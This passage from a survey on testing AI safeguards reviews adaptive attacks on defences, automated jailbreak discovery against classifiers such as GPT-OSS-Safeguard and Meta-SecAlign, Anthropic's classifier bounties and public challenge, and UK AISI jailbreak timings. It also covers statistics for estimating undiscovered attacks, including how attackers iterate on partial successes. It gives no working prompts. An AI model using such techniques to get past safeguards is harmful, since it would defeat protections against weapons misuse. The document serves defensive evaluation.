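6. For language models, add skilled human testers and tell them about the defence. In 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues gave to both, contestants in a prize competition collectively beat every one, while the automated search beat 69%.
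7. Check successful attacks by hand, because automated graders make mistakes, and report false alarms and lost usefulness alongside the success rate.
8. Release the code and the trained model so that others can repeat the test.

Failing one of the five checks for hidden gradients is a sign that the attack isn't working properly, but passing them all is much weaker evidence that it is. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checks miss some cases, particularly in defences that add random noise inside the network.

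It is also hard to distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack. *APEX* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents and reports 0% attack success in its own adaptive tests, with little loss of usefulness. The developers also tried an automated attack on a further benchmark, but left it out of the results because it did barely better than the original attacks. They acknowledge that other attacks might be more effective there. Until an outside team tries to break the defence, the 0% is no better supported than the near-zero figures originally reported for most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested.

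### Selection and budgets

Published re-tests may overstate how often defences fail, because researchers may choose defences they expect to break, and a team that fails to break one probably has less to publish. This concern applies least to the 2018 study, which examined every defence at the conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrate different ideas, and say they reported every one they selected, whatever the result.

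The objection is stronger against the 2025 study. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because their attacks were bound to fail against these in most of the scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks. All twelve defences they did test failed, although developers' own tests had given most of them almost perfect scores. The result is therefore better evidence about those tests than about defences in general, and it is not an estimate of how many defences would fail.

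Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take, so they assume an attacker with ample computing power. Their search also received the filters' confidence scores, which a company can hide, and it faced no account bans. In their human competition, a defence called MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one model from 11.1% to 0.4%. That would discourage many lone attackers, but if attempts were independent, 500 of them would still have about an 87% chance of at least one success ($1-0.996^{500}$).

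Some of the successful attacks also required few resources. Zhang and colleagues allowed ten rounds per page and used a small, freely available model to write the attacks. These studies did not measure how long skilled testers need to break commercial systems.

### Automated discovery of attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) then presented a program that assembled attacks from reusable parts. In a test on 24 defences, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of the models, and did about as well or better on the rest. People still supplied the parts, which they took from earlier hand-made attacks.

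In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without human help. They gave AI agents the code of 75 image defences and counted a defence as broken if an agent's attack cut its accuracy to less than half of its original value. The best agent broke 18 of the 24 defences that were teaching exercises with tidy code, while the best result on the 51 from real research projects was only 11.

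Most of those failures were due more to software problems than to the defences' robustness. The best agent on the real projects got only 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. No agent broke any of the 16 that used an outdated version of one programming library. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 depending on the model, so trying all 75 defences cost less than $300. The published version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that newer agents, taken together, broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises.

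*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to invent better attack algorithms for language models. The agents started with a library of more than 30 published methods, then wrote, tested and revised new ones with little human involvement. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safeguard classifier that OpenAI has released for anyone to download. On 40 test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published method got past the classifier 47.5% of the time, and the best new one did so 80% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the rates were 82% and 100%, even though the agents had developed the new method on unrelated models.

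These attacks need white-box access, so they do not work directly on a classifier that a company keeps on its own servers. The agents mostly recombined and adjusted published ideas, and did much worse without the library. But people designing adaptive attacks had also spent much of their effort fitting known techniques to new defences. Automated search has also become more effective against deployed products. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports that its automated researcher succeeded against commercial coding agents in 47.0% of single attempts on average, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier search method.

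Automating attack discovery makes older robustness figures less reliable, because it should produce better attacks sooner. Estimates of attacker effort, such as the evasion time in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, probably become outdated even faster, since automation directly reduces the effort needed. A valid mathematical certificate remains valid as attacks improve.

Developers can use the same tools before release, and *Claudini* proposes automated attack research as the minimum test for any new defence. Such a test would have exposed Meta-SecAlign's weakness before publication, but developers would still need a way to fix the weaknesses it found.

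## Red teaming of safeguards in use

Re-tests of published defences show whether someone can break them, but anyone deciding whether to deploy a safeguard also needs to know how much work it takes to break. Companies try to measure this by red teaming, having people attack a system to find its flaws. The most detailed published results concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its chatbot Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

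### From written rules to a working filter

Sharma and colleagues have a language model write the training examples from a constitution, their list of permitted and forbidden topics. For example, the constitution for chemical weapons forbids purifying restricted chemicals and permits explaining high-school chemistry. The model that writes the examples lacks the usual training to refuse, and another model removes any refusals that remain. Translation, rewording and known jailbreak styles then add variety, often in combination. Classifiers trained with more data, or with more kinds of variation, generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

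The output classifier has to judge an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, but each training label describes a whole answer. Sharma and colleagues train it on a mixture of its current score and its highest score so far:

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}s_\tau$$

Here $s_t$ is the classifier's score after $t$ tokens, and $p_t$ is the prediction that training compares with the label. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third prediction is 0.2 at the start of training and 0.7 at the end. Using the maximum score so far suits the finished system, because a filter cannot undo its decision to cut off an answer, but doing so from the start can make training unstable.

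The developer sets the thresholds last, based on how many false alarms it will tolerate. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the rate of wrongful refusals in longer conversations, and could wrongly refuse at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, it could add at most 5 percentage points. The share of attacks that the filter catches therefore follows from these limits, not from a safety target set in advance.

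This is adversarial training in a looser sense than Mądry and colleagues' method, because the automated pipeline does not search for inputs that fool the classifier's current weights. Red teamers do that, and Anthropic has trained classifiers on some of their conversations, so the search for new attacks happens once per testing campaign instead of once per batch.

### The first bounty programme and the public challenge

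In 2024, Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty programme with HackerOne, a company that organises paid searches for security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, who ranged from university professors to newcomers, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active and estimate that they spent a total of 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417).

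The participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives, though nine contained such answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the full level of detail, the best report contained answers to five questions, and the best tester got answers to six across all their reports.

One reported attack seemed to succeed completely, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as a failure of the classifier. It would still count towards the residual risk of the whole system, because an attacker can also exploit bugs in the surrounding software.

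The prototype filter refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. In many of the best reports, testers exploited the grading more than they defeated the filter. An automated grader gave points for each expected technical detail, so testers could score by getting very long answers or by rewording questions until they looked harmless.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the testers' prompts to see which layer of protection mattered most. The attack success rate was about 16% against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

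Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify the stricter goal by arguing that weapons take many steps to make. In a simplified version of their model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each step, based on the best tester's result. The chance of getting detailed answers on all 20 steps of a process is then about 1 in 27,000 ($0.6^{20}$). But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of help. An attacker who can combine several jailbreaks, or look up the missing steps in a textbook, has much better odds, which supports Willison's objection.

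Sharma and colleagues then built a version that used less compute and had a longer list of permitted topics. Against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to their summary of the project. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be chance. Running the classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

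These prompts were fixed, but the public challenge that followed let attackers adapt. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the participant who found the borderline one had to supply parts of an answer. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports the same outcome and $55,000 in prizes.

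Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses. But a determined attacker would have more than a week.

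### One classifier for the whole exchange

Later testing showed that attackers could still get past the pair of classifiers by disguising their requests and the answers. The disguises also made Claude less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper on the classifiers' successor, that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce its capability even less.

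The first change was the exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then checks it again together with the answer as the answer is generated. It takes about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model processes every answer.

The second change was a two-stage cascade. A small classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the main one, screens all traffic and passes on roughly 10% of it. Because it only refers exchanges to the main classifier, it can flag them far more readily than a filter that refuses outright. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for more than three quarters of that, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a replacement that used less.

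They chose a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. In their example, a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger it, and weight the training loss at each position by

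$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{k}e^{\bar z_k}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at position $t$. Suppose a harmful answer has a harmless opening with a score of −3 and a dangerous passage with a score of 3. The opening then gets about 0.2% of the weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for treating it as harmless. In a harmless answer, a high score anywhere would get most of the weight and a heavy penalty.

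In the final, production-grade system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of both scores. Two classifiers trained for the same task usually share mistakes, which limits the value of adding a second one. The probe shared fewer mistakes with the separate classifier than two separate classifiers shared with each other, probably because it uses Claude's internal state instead of the text. The second layer therefore adds some value, though the comparison used recorded attacks, not attackers trying to fool both layers at once.

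### Four systems compared

Testers again tried to get answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious vulnerability as an attack that obtains answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Discovery rate per 1,000 | Computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
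|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the firmest result in the table. The production system uses less than a twentieth as much compute as the older pair and refuses about 0.05% of requests. The paper compares this refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but Anthropic's later version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists may see more refusals than the average suggests.

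The discovery rates are much less certain because the counts are small. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence that the production system is stronger. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with their grading criteria, and stopped deducting attempts from a limited credit. The last change can lower the discovery rate without any improvement in the classifier, since testers may send more prompts with less thought behind each. In the last test, they sent about two prompts a minute.

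The time needed to find a vulnerability follows a less consistent pattern. Four of the 13 attacks on the older pair worked on all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. The cascade had the same discovery rate as the exchange classifier, but its five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours each. The single vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours.

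In 569,000 attempts, no bounty participant found an attack on the cascade that worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, more skilled people outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks in the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote doesn't concern the production system, but it is a good reason not to treat a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak as proof that none exists.

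### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. For one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got it to help with biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new attack.

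The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this roughly 40-fold increase as a change "between model generations", but AISI compares two unnamed leading systems and does not describe the second as a successor to the first. The comparison shows that a company can make a system much harder to break. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and one of them depended on whether somebody had already published an attack.

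The differences between systems of the same period are almost as large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a conference talk, Xander Davies of AISI described one model that his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse but 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. This helps explain why a company can report strong safeguards in the same week that people post new jailbreaks on social media, since the report and the jailbreaks may concern different kinds of request.

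More capable models are not much more resistant to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to companies' spending on classifiers and special training. If he is right, safeguards will improve only where companies pay for them, and most companies have concentrated on biology.

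### GPT-5.5 and later models

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak got the model to give forbidden hacking help on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

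Safeguards may have improved even though six hours is close to the seven in the 2025 biology test, because the two tests covered different systems and different harms, and in 2025 it was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which gives the same six-hour figure, also describes a test on an unnamed system. The system refused at first, but gave a detailed recipe for a lethal mixture after AISI's software sent it thousands of automated prompts.

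OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports more reassuring results for biology. Expert testers got past the model's own refusals, but the full set of safeguards at launch blocked all the serious jailbreaks that the testing had identified and verified. Blocking these jailbreaks was necessary, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks, because a defence can stop every attack on a fixed list and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

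For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, alongside human and outside testers. The search found some jailbreaks, and OpenAI improved the safeguards to cover them, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the company checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. The gain seems large, but OpenAI measured it on its own tests. The result cannot be converted into hours of attacker effort, so it does not show whether AISI's experts would need more than six hours for Astra.

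### What attacker effort measures

In red teaming, "hours of effort" can mean at least two things, the total time all testers spent and the time a successful tester took, and these can differ widely. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, but the one who found the serious vulnerability spent 30. AISI's figures of six and seven hours are also times taken by successful attackers, so they are better compared with the 30 hours. However, the tester who took 30 hours was one of many, and another equally skilled tester might have needed far longer or failed.

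Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. The 2024 bounty programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low pay for skilled security work. It also paid participants once an answer reached half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had no reason to look for something stronger. In the public challenge, Anthropic announced the cash prizes on the third day, and all four successes came after that. The money may have helped, but participants had also had more time to learn.

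Skill and inside knowledge matter at least as much. Anthropic described its prototype's design to bounty participants. AISI's experts had more help, because both Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public tools and details of the safeguards, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Most criminals would have neither, so AISI's times probably underestimate what a novice would need. But a novice does not have to find an attack if an expert has already published one, as was the case for AISI's 10-minute result.

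Red teamers can do more in an hour each year because their tools improve. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If experts with such tools need six hours to break a safeguard in 2026, it may or may not be stronger than one that took seven hours in 2025. To find out, testers would have to attack the old and new systems with the same tools.

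The same attacks can produce different headline results depending on how success is defined. Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak from its 2024 bounty programme because no report covered all ten questions, but nine reports covered at least seven. These would probably have counted as serious vulnerabilities under a standard like the 2026 one, which requires six questions out of eight. The 2026 paper also defines a universal jailbreak at one point as a strategy that works on a majority of the questions. The production system's single vulnerability meets that definition, so the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak holds only under the stricter definition, which requires all eight.

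Graders also make errors. In the public challenge, a better procedure would have changed 0.26% of the automated grader's decisions. Serious vulnerabilities are so rare that even a few wrong decisions could change the number found.

A developer's test and an independent one can produce different results without either being wrong. Anthropic's bounty programmes covered only the domain that its classifiers defend, mostly used outside volunteers, and used a strict definition of success. AISI's experts do this work full-time, have privileged access, and also test less protected kinds of request. Developers also have a commercial interest in a good result and choose the questions and scoring, so independent tests deserve more weight on whether a bypass exists. Bounty programmes are more useful for comparing versions of one system, if the rules stay the same.

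These differences matter for any acceptance threshold based on time. Suppose a developer may deploy a filter only if finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 1,000 hours. Anthropic's production system would pass if all testers' hours counted, a total of 1,736, and a jailbreak had to work on all eight questions. It would fail if only one successful tester's hours counted and six questions were enough, because that took 30 hours.

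## Estimating the attacks not yet found

Red teamers find only some of the attacks that would work on a classifier. To compare the classifier's residual risk with an acceptance threshold, a developer also has to estimate how often attacks that nobody has tried yet would succeed. Statisticians can estimate the frequency of events they have not seen, and software engineers have borrowed several of their methods. Most of these methods assume that the tests are a random sample of what will happen later, and that assumption fits attacks poorly.

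### What a count of failures can support

If testers make $n$ independent attempts to get past a filter, each with probability $p$ of success, the probability that they all fail is $(1-p)^n$. When all $n$ attempts do fail, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability equals 5%. For large $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 3,000 failed attempts support a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000 would succeed.

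The strictest level of IEC 61508 allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Supporting a claim that a classifier meets that limit would take 30,000 unsuccessful attempts. The testers of Anthropic's production system made about 114 attempts an hour, so they would need about 260 hours. But a chatbot's filter faces far more attempts, so it needs a much lower failure rate. Supporting a limit of 1 in a million would take 3 million unsuccessful attempts, or about 26,000 hours at the same pace.

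If some attempts succeed, the Poisson distribution gives a similar limit. It describes counts of rare, independent events. If testers would find $\mu$ vulnerabilities on average, the chance that they find exactly $k$ is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

The 95% interval excludes any $\mu$ that gives less than a 2.5% chance of a count at or below the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count at or above it. For a count of 1, the interval runs from 0.025 to 5.57. The production system had one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, so its true rate could be from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a more than 200-fold range.

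The intervals below are not Anthropic's own figures. They come from applying the Poisson formula to the counts that Cunningham and colleagues published.

| System | Observed rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system with probe | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

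All four intervals overlap, but that does not rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare two systems directly. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older pair and one in the production system, which received 22% of the combined attempts. If both were equally vulnerable, the chance that at most one of the 14 would be in the production system is about 15%. Testers would have needed about 300,000 attempts on the production system, still with only one success, to bring that chance below the conventional 5%.

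The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the two older ones. The same calculation gives about 0.045 for this comparison, which is modest evidence that the newer designs are better. But choosing how to group the systems after seeing the results gives several chances to get below 0.05.

These calculations also make several assumptions:

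- Every attempt on a system has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts.
- The testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers.
- The number of attempts is right. Cunningham and colleagues left out testers whose prompts the classifier refused 5% of the time or less, since they might have been using the free access for something else. This rule could also exclude a skilled tester who rarely triggered the filter.
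- Testers reported what they found. For the last two systems, Anthropic reduced the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so a tester whose attack only just counted as a serious vulnerability had less reason to submit it.
- The systems faced equivalent tests. In fact, Anthropic changed the rules between tests, and the classifiers protected different versions of Claude.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

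Engineers had a similar problem with aircraft software, which had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish this. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and an observer has no other information about its reliability. Under their model, the probability that it runs for at least another $t$ hours without failing is

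$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. The requirement is still reasonable, because a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft used for 30 years.

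The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long a system that has survived red teaming will continue to resist attack. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. If hours of attack were interchangeable, the system would have a 50% chance of lasting another 1,736 hours, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 15,600, which a thousand attackers could put in over two working days.

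An observer with good reason to trust a program in advance needs to test it less. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that the median time to the next failure is a million hours, must essentially believe that before testing starts. A developer's track record can't justify that much confidence. If all $n$ products made with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Defences against adversarial examples have a much worse record, since outside teams have broken most of those they re-tested.

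Fixing failures as they appear helps less and less. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, so nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, and the remaining ones can be extremely rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so repeatedly.

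A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence in a repaired program requires another long run without failures. This applies even more strongly to a classifier, because retraining can change every weight, while a bug fix may change only a few lines of code. Testers' attempts to attack the old weights are therefore weaker evidence about the new ones.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed their argument about 20 years after writing it. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but it was then uncertain whether the test equipment could recognise a failure. Red teaming has the same problem because its automated graders occasionally make mistakes. Millions of extra attempts would be of little use without a more accurate grader.

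Littlewood and Strigini also denied other writers' claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wanted each claim to include a confidence level, so that others could judge whether the necessary testing was affordable. A developer could follow this advice by claiming, for example, 95% confidence that the rate of successful attacks is below 0.03 per thousand attempts, instead of reporting only that testers found one vulnerability.

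### Estimating from what testers found only once

The rule of three uses only the number of failures. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that also uses how varied the results are, in connection with their wartime work on German naval ciphers. As The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains, the Good–Turing method estimates the probability of an event that has never occurred before. The estimate is

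$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tests and $f_1$ is the number of kinds of result that appeared exactly once.

Suppose testers send 1,000 prompts to a filter and 30 get through. Of these, 20 use translation, 6 use role-play, and the other 4 each use a different technique that appears only once. The estimated chance that the next prompt reveals a new technique is 4 in 1,000, because exactly four of the prompts used a technique that would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999.

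Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme counted paths through the code the way an ecologist counts species. In a test of software that reads JPEG images, 447 paths had appeared exactly once after 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance was about 0.8 in a million.

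No input had crashed the software by then. Since any crash would count as a new species, the chance that the next input would cause one was at most the same 8 in 10 million. The rule of three gives a smaller upper limit on this chance, about 2 in 100 million, but it does not measure how much of the software's behaviour the tests had missed. Böhme also estimated that the fuzzer had found about 98% of the paths it could reach, and that it would need another 1.3 million inputs to find the next one.

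These estimates cover only inputs that the same fuzzer could generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that the estimated risk applies to an attacker whose resources are similar to the tester's or smaller, and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. The paper proposes that certification companies set thresholds for risk estimated this way. A certificate for a chatbot's filter would need a similar condition, such as that attackers are no more skilled than the red team.

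To apply the method to red teaming, a developer would have to sort successful attacks by technique. If the 13 serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's older classifiers used 13 different techniques, the chance that the next attempt would reveal a new one would be about 13 in 695,000. If they used four techniques, each found at least twice, the estimate would be zero. The developer would then have four known gaps to close, which is a much smaller job than preparing for a steady supply of new ones. If testers have found only one vulnerability, as in the production system, the Good–Turing estimate equals the discovery rate and adds no information.

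The estimate becomes less reliable when testers learn from earlier attempts. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to generate more. Böhme's early experiments suggested that the estimates still worked reasonably well with such a fuzzer. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later showed that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the true risk, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell below a threshold might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer before the true risk did. Böhme and colleagues proposed estimators that correct for this, but the corrections are for fuzzers, whose rules for generating inputs are known. No one can write down such rules for a human tester.

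Good–Turing estimates can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a rarely used branch containing about 1,000 pieces of code. The first input to enter the branch covers all of them. If this happens on the 100th input, 1,021 pieces of code have each been reached by only one input, and the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached something no other input did, which here number three, giving an estimate of 0.03. On real programs, this correction cut the typical error to about a fifth.

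Red teamers can make the same mistake by counting answers instead of jailbreaks. A single jailbreak that gets answers to eight forbidden questions is one discovery, and counting it as eight would exaggerate the chance of finding another jailbreak.

### Forecasting rare failures in language models

A chatbot can pass a small test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a much smaller test. Their method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always seem safe if a tester sends it once. Recording the probability instead of a pass or fail shows how close each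 prompt came to causing a failure.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. A developer can therefore measure the trend in a small sample and extend it to a larger one. As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the trend continued, the riskiest of 10 million prompts would have a 1 in 100 chance. The developer would then expect a serious problem at that scale, even if the test had produced no dangerous answers.

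The forecasts predicted several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained. That is a large improvement on the rule of three, which gives only an upper limit and does not show where failures will start. But a thousandfold extension of a 10,000-prompt test reaches only 10 million prompts, a hundredth of a billion. The forecasts also require later prompts to resemble those in the test, so they are better suited to estimating the risk that ordinary use will eventually produce a bad answer than the risk that somebody will invent a new kind of jailbreak.

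Developers also want to see what rare failures look like, so that they can prevent them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur by chance. It defines each behaviour as a text pattern, related to problems such as profanity or switching languages, and measures how varied and realistic the examples are, and how much computation they take to generate. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which collects real examples by ordinary sampling and trains a copy of the model to produce more. This baseline takes a lot of computation for the rarest behaviours. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, collecting 100 examples requires sampling about 100 million answers.

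### How attackers break the assumptions

Attackers and red teamers often send many versions of the same idea, so their attempts are not independent. If the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system were 198 ideas with 1,000 variations each, the one success would mean that one idea in 198 worked. The upper limit on the success rate would then be about 2.8% of ideas, which is much less reassuring than 0.028 per thousand attempts.

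A developer can avoid part of this problem by counting people instead of prompts. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty programme, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, up to 1.6% of similar people might succeed with similar time and incentives. In the public challenge a few months later, which used a different version of the filter, 4 of the 339 participants (about 1.2%) passed all eight levels. Counting people gives a much weaker guarantee than counting prompts, but it is more relevant to whether anyone will get through.

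Neither count covers people with more skill or better tools than the testers. Bounty participants found no jailbreak of Anthropic's two-stage cascade that worked on all eight questions. By the rule of three, the upper limit for such jailbreaks is therefore about 1 in 190,000 attempts. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, which is consistent with the limit because it applies only to attempts like those in the programme.

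Attackers also concentrate on whatever almost works. Suppose 1 random prompt in a million gets a full answer past a filter, 1 in 1,000 gets a partial answer, and 1 in 100 variations on a prompt that got a partial answer gets a full one. Someone sending random prompts would need about a million attempts to get a full answer. Someone who waited for a partial answer and then varied that prompt would need about 1,100. A developer who tested the filter only with random prompts would overestimate the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 900.

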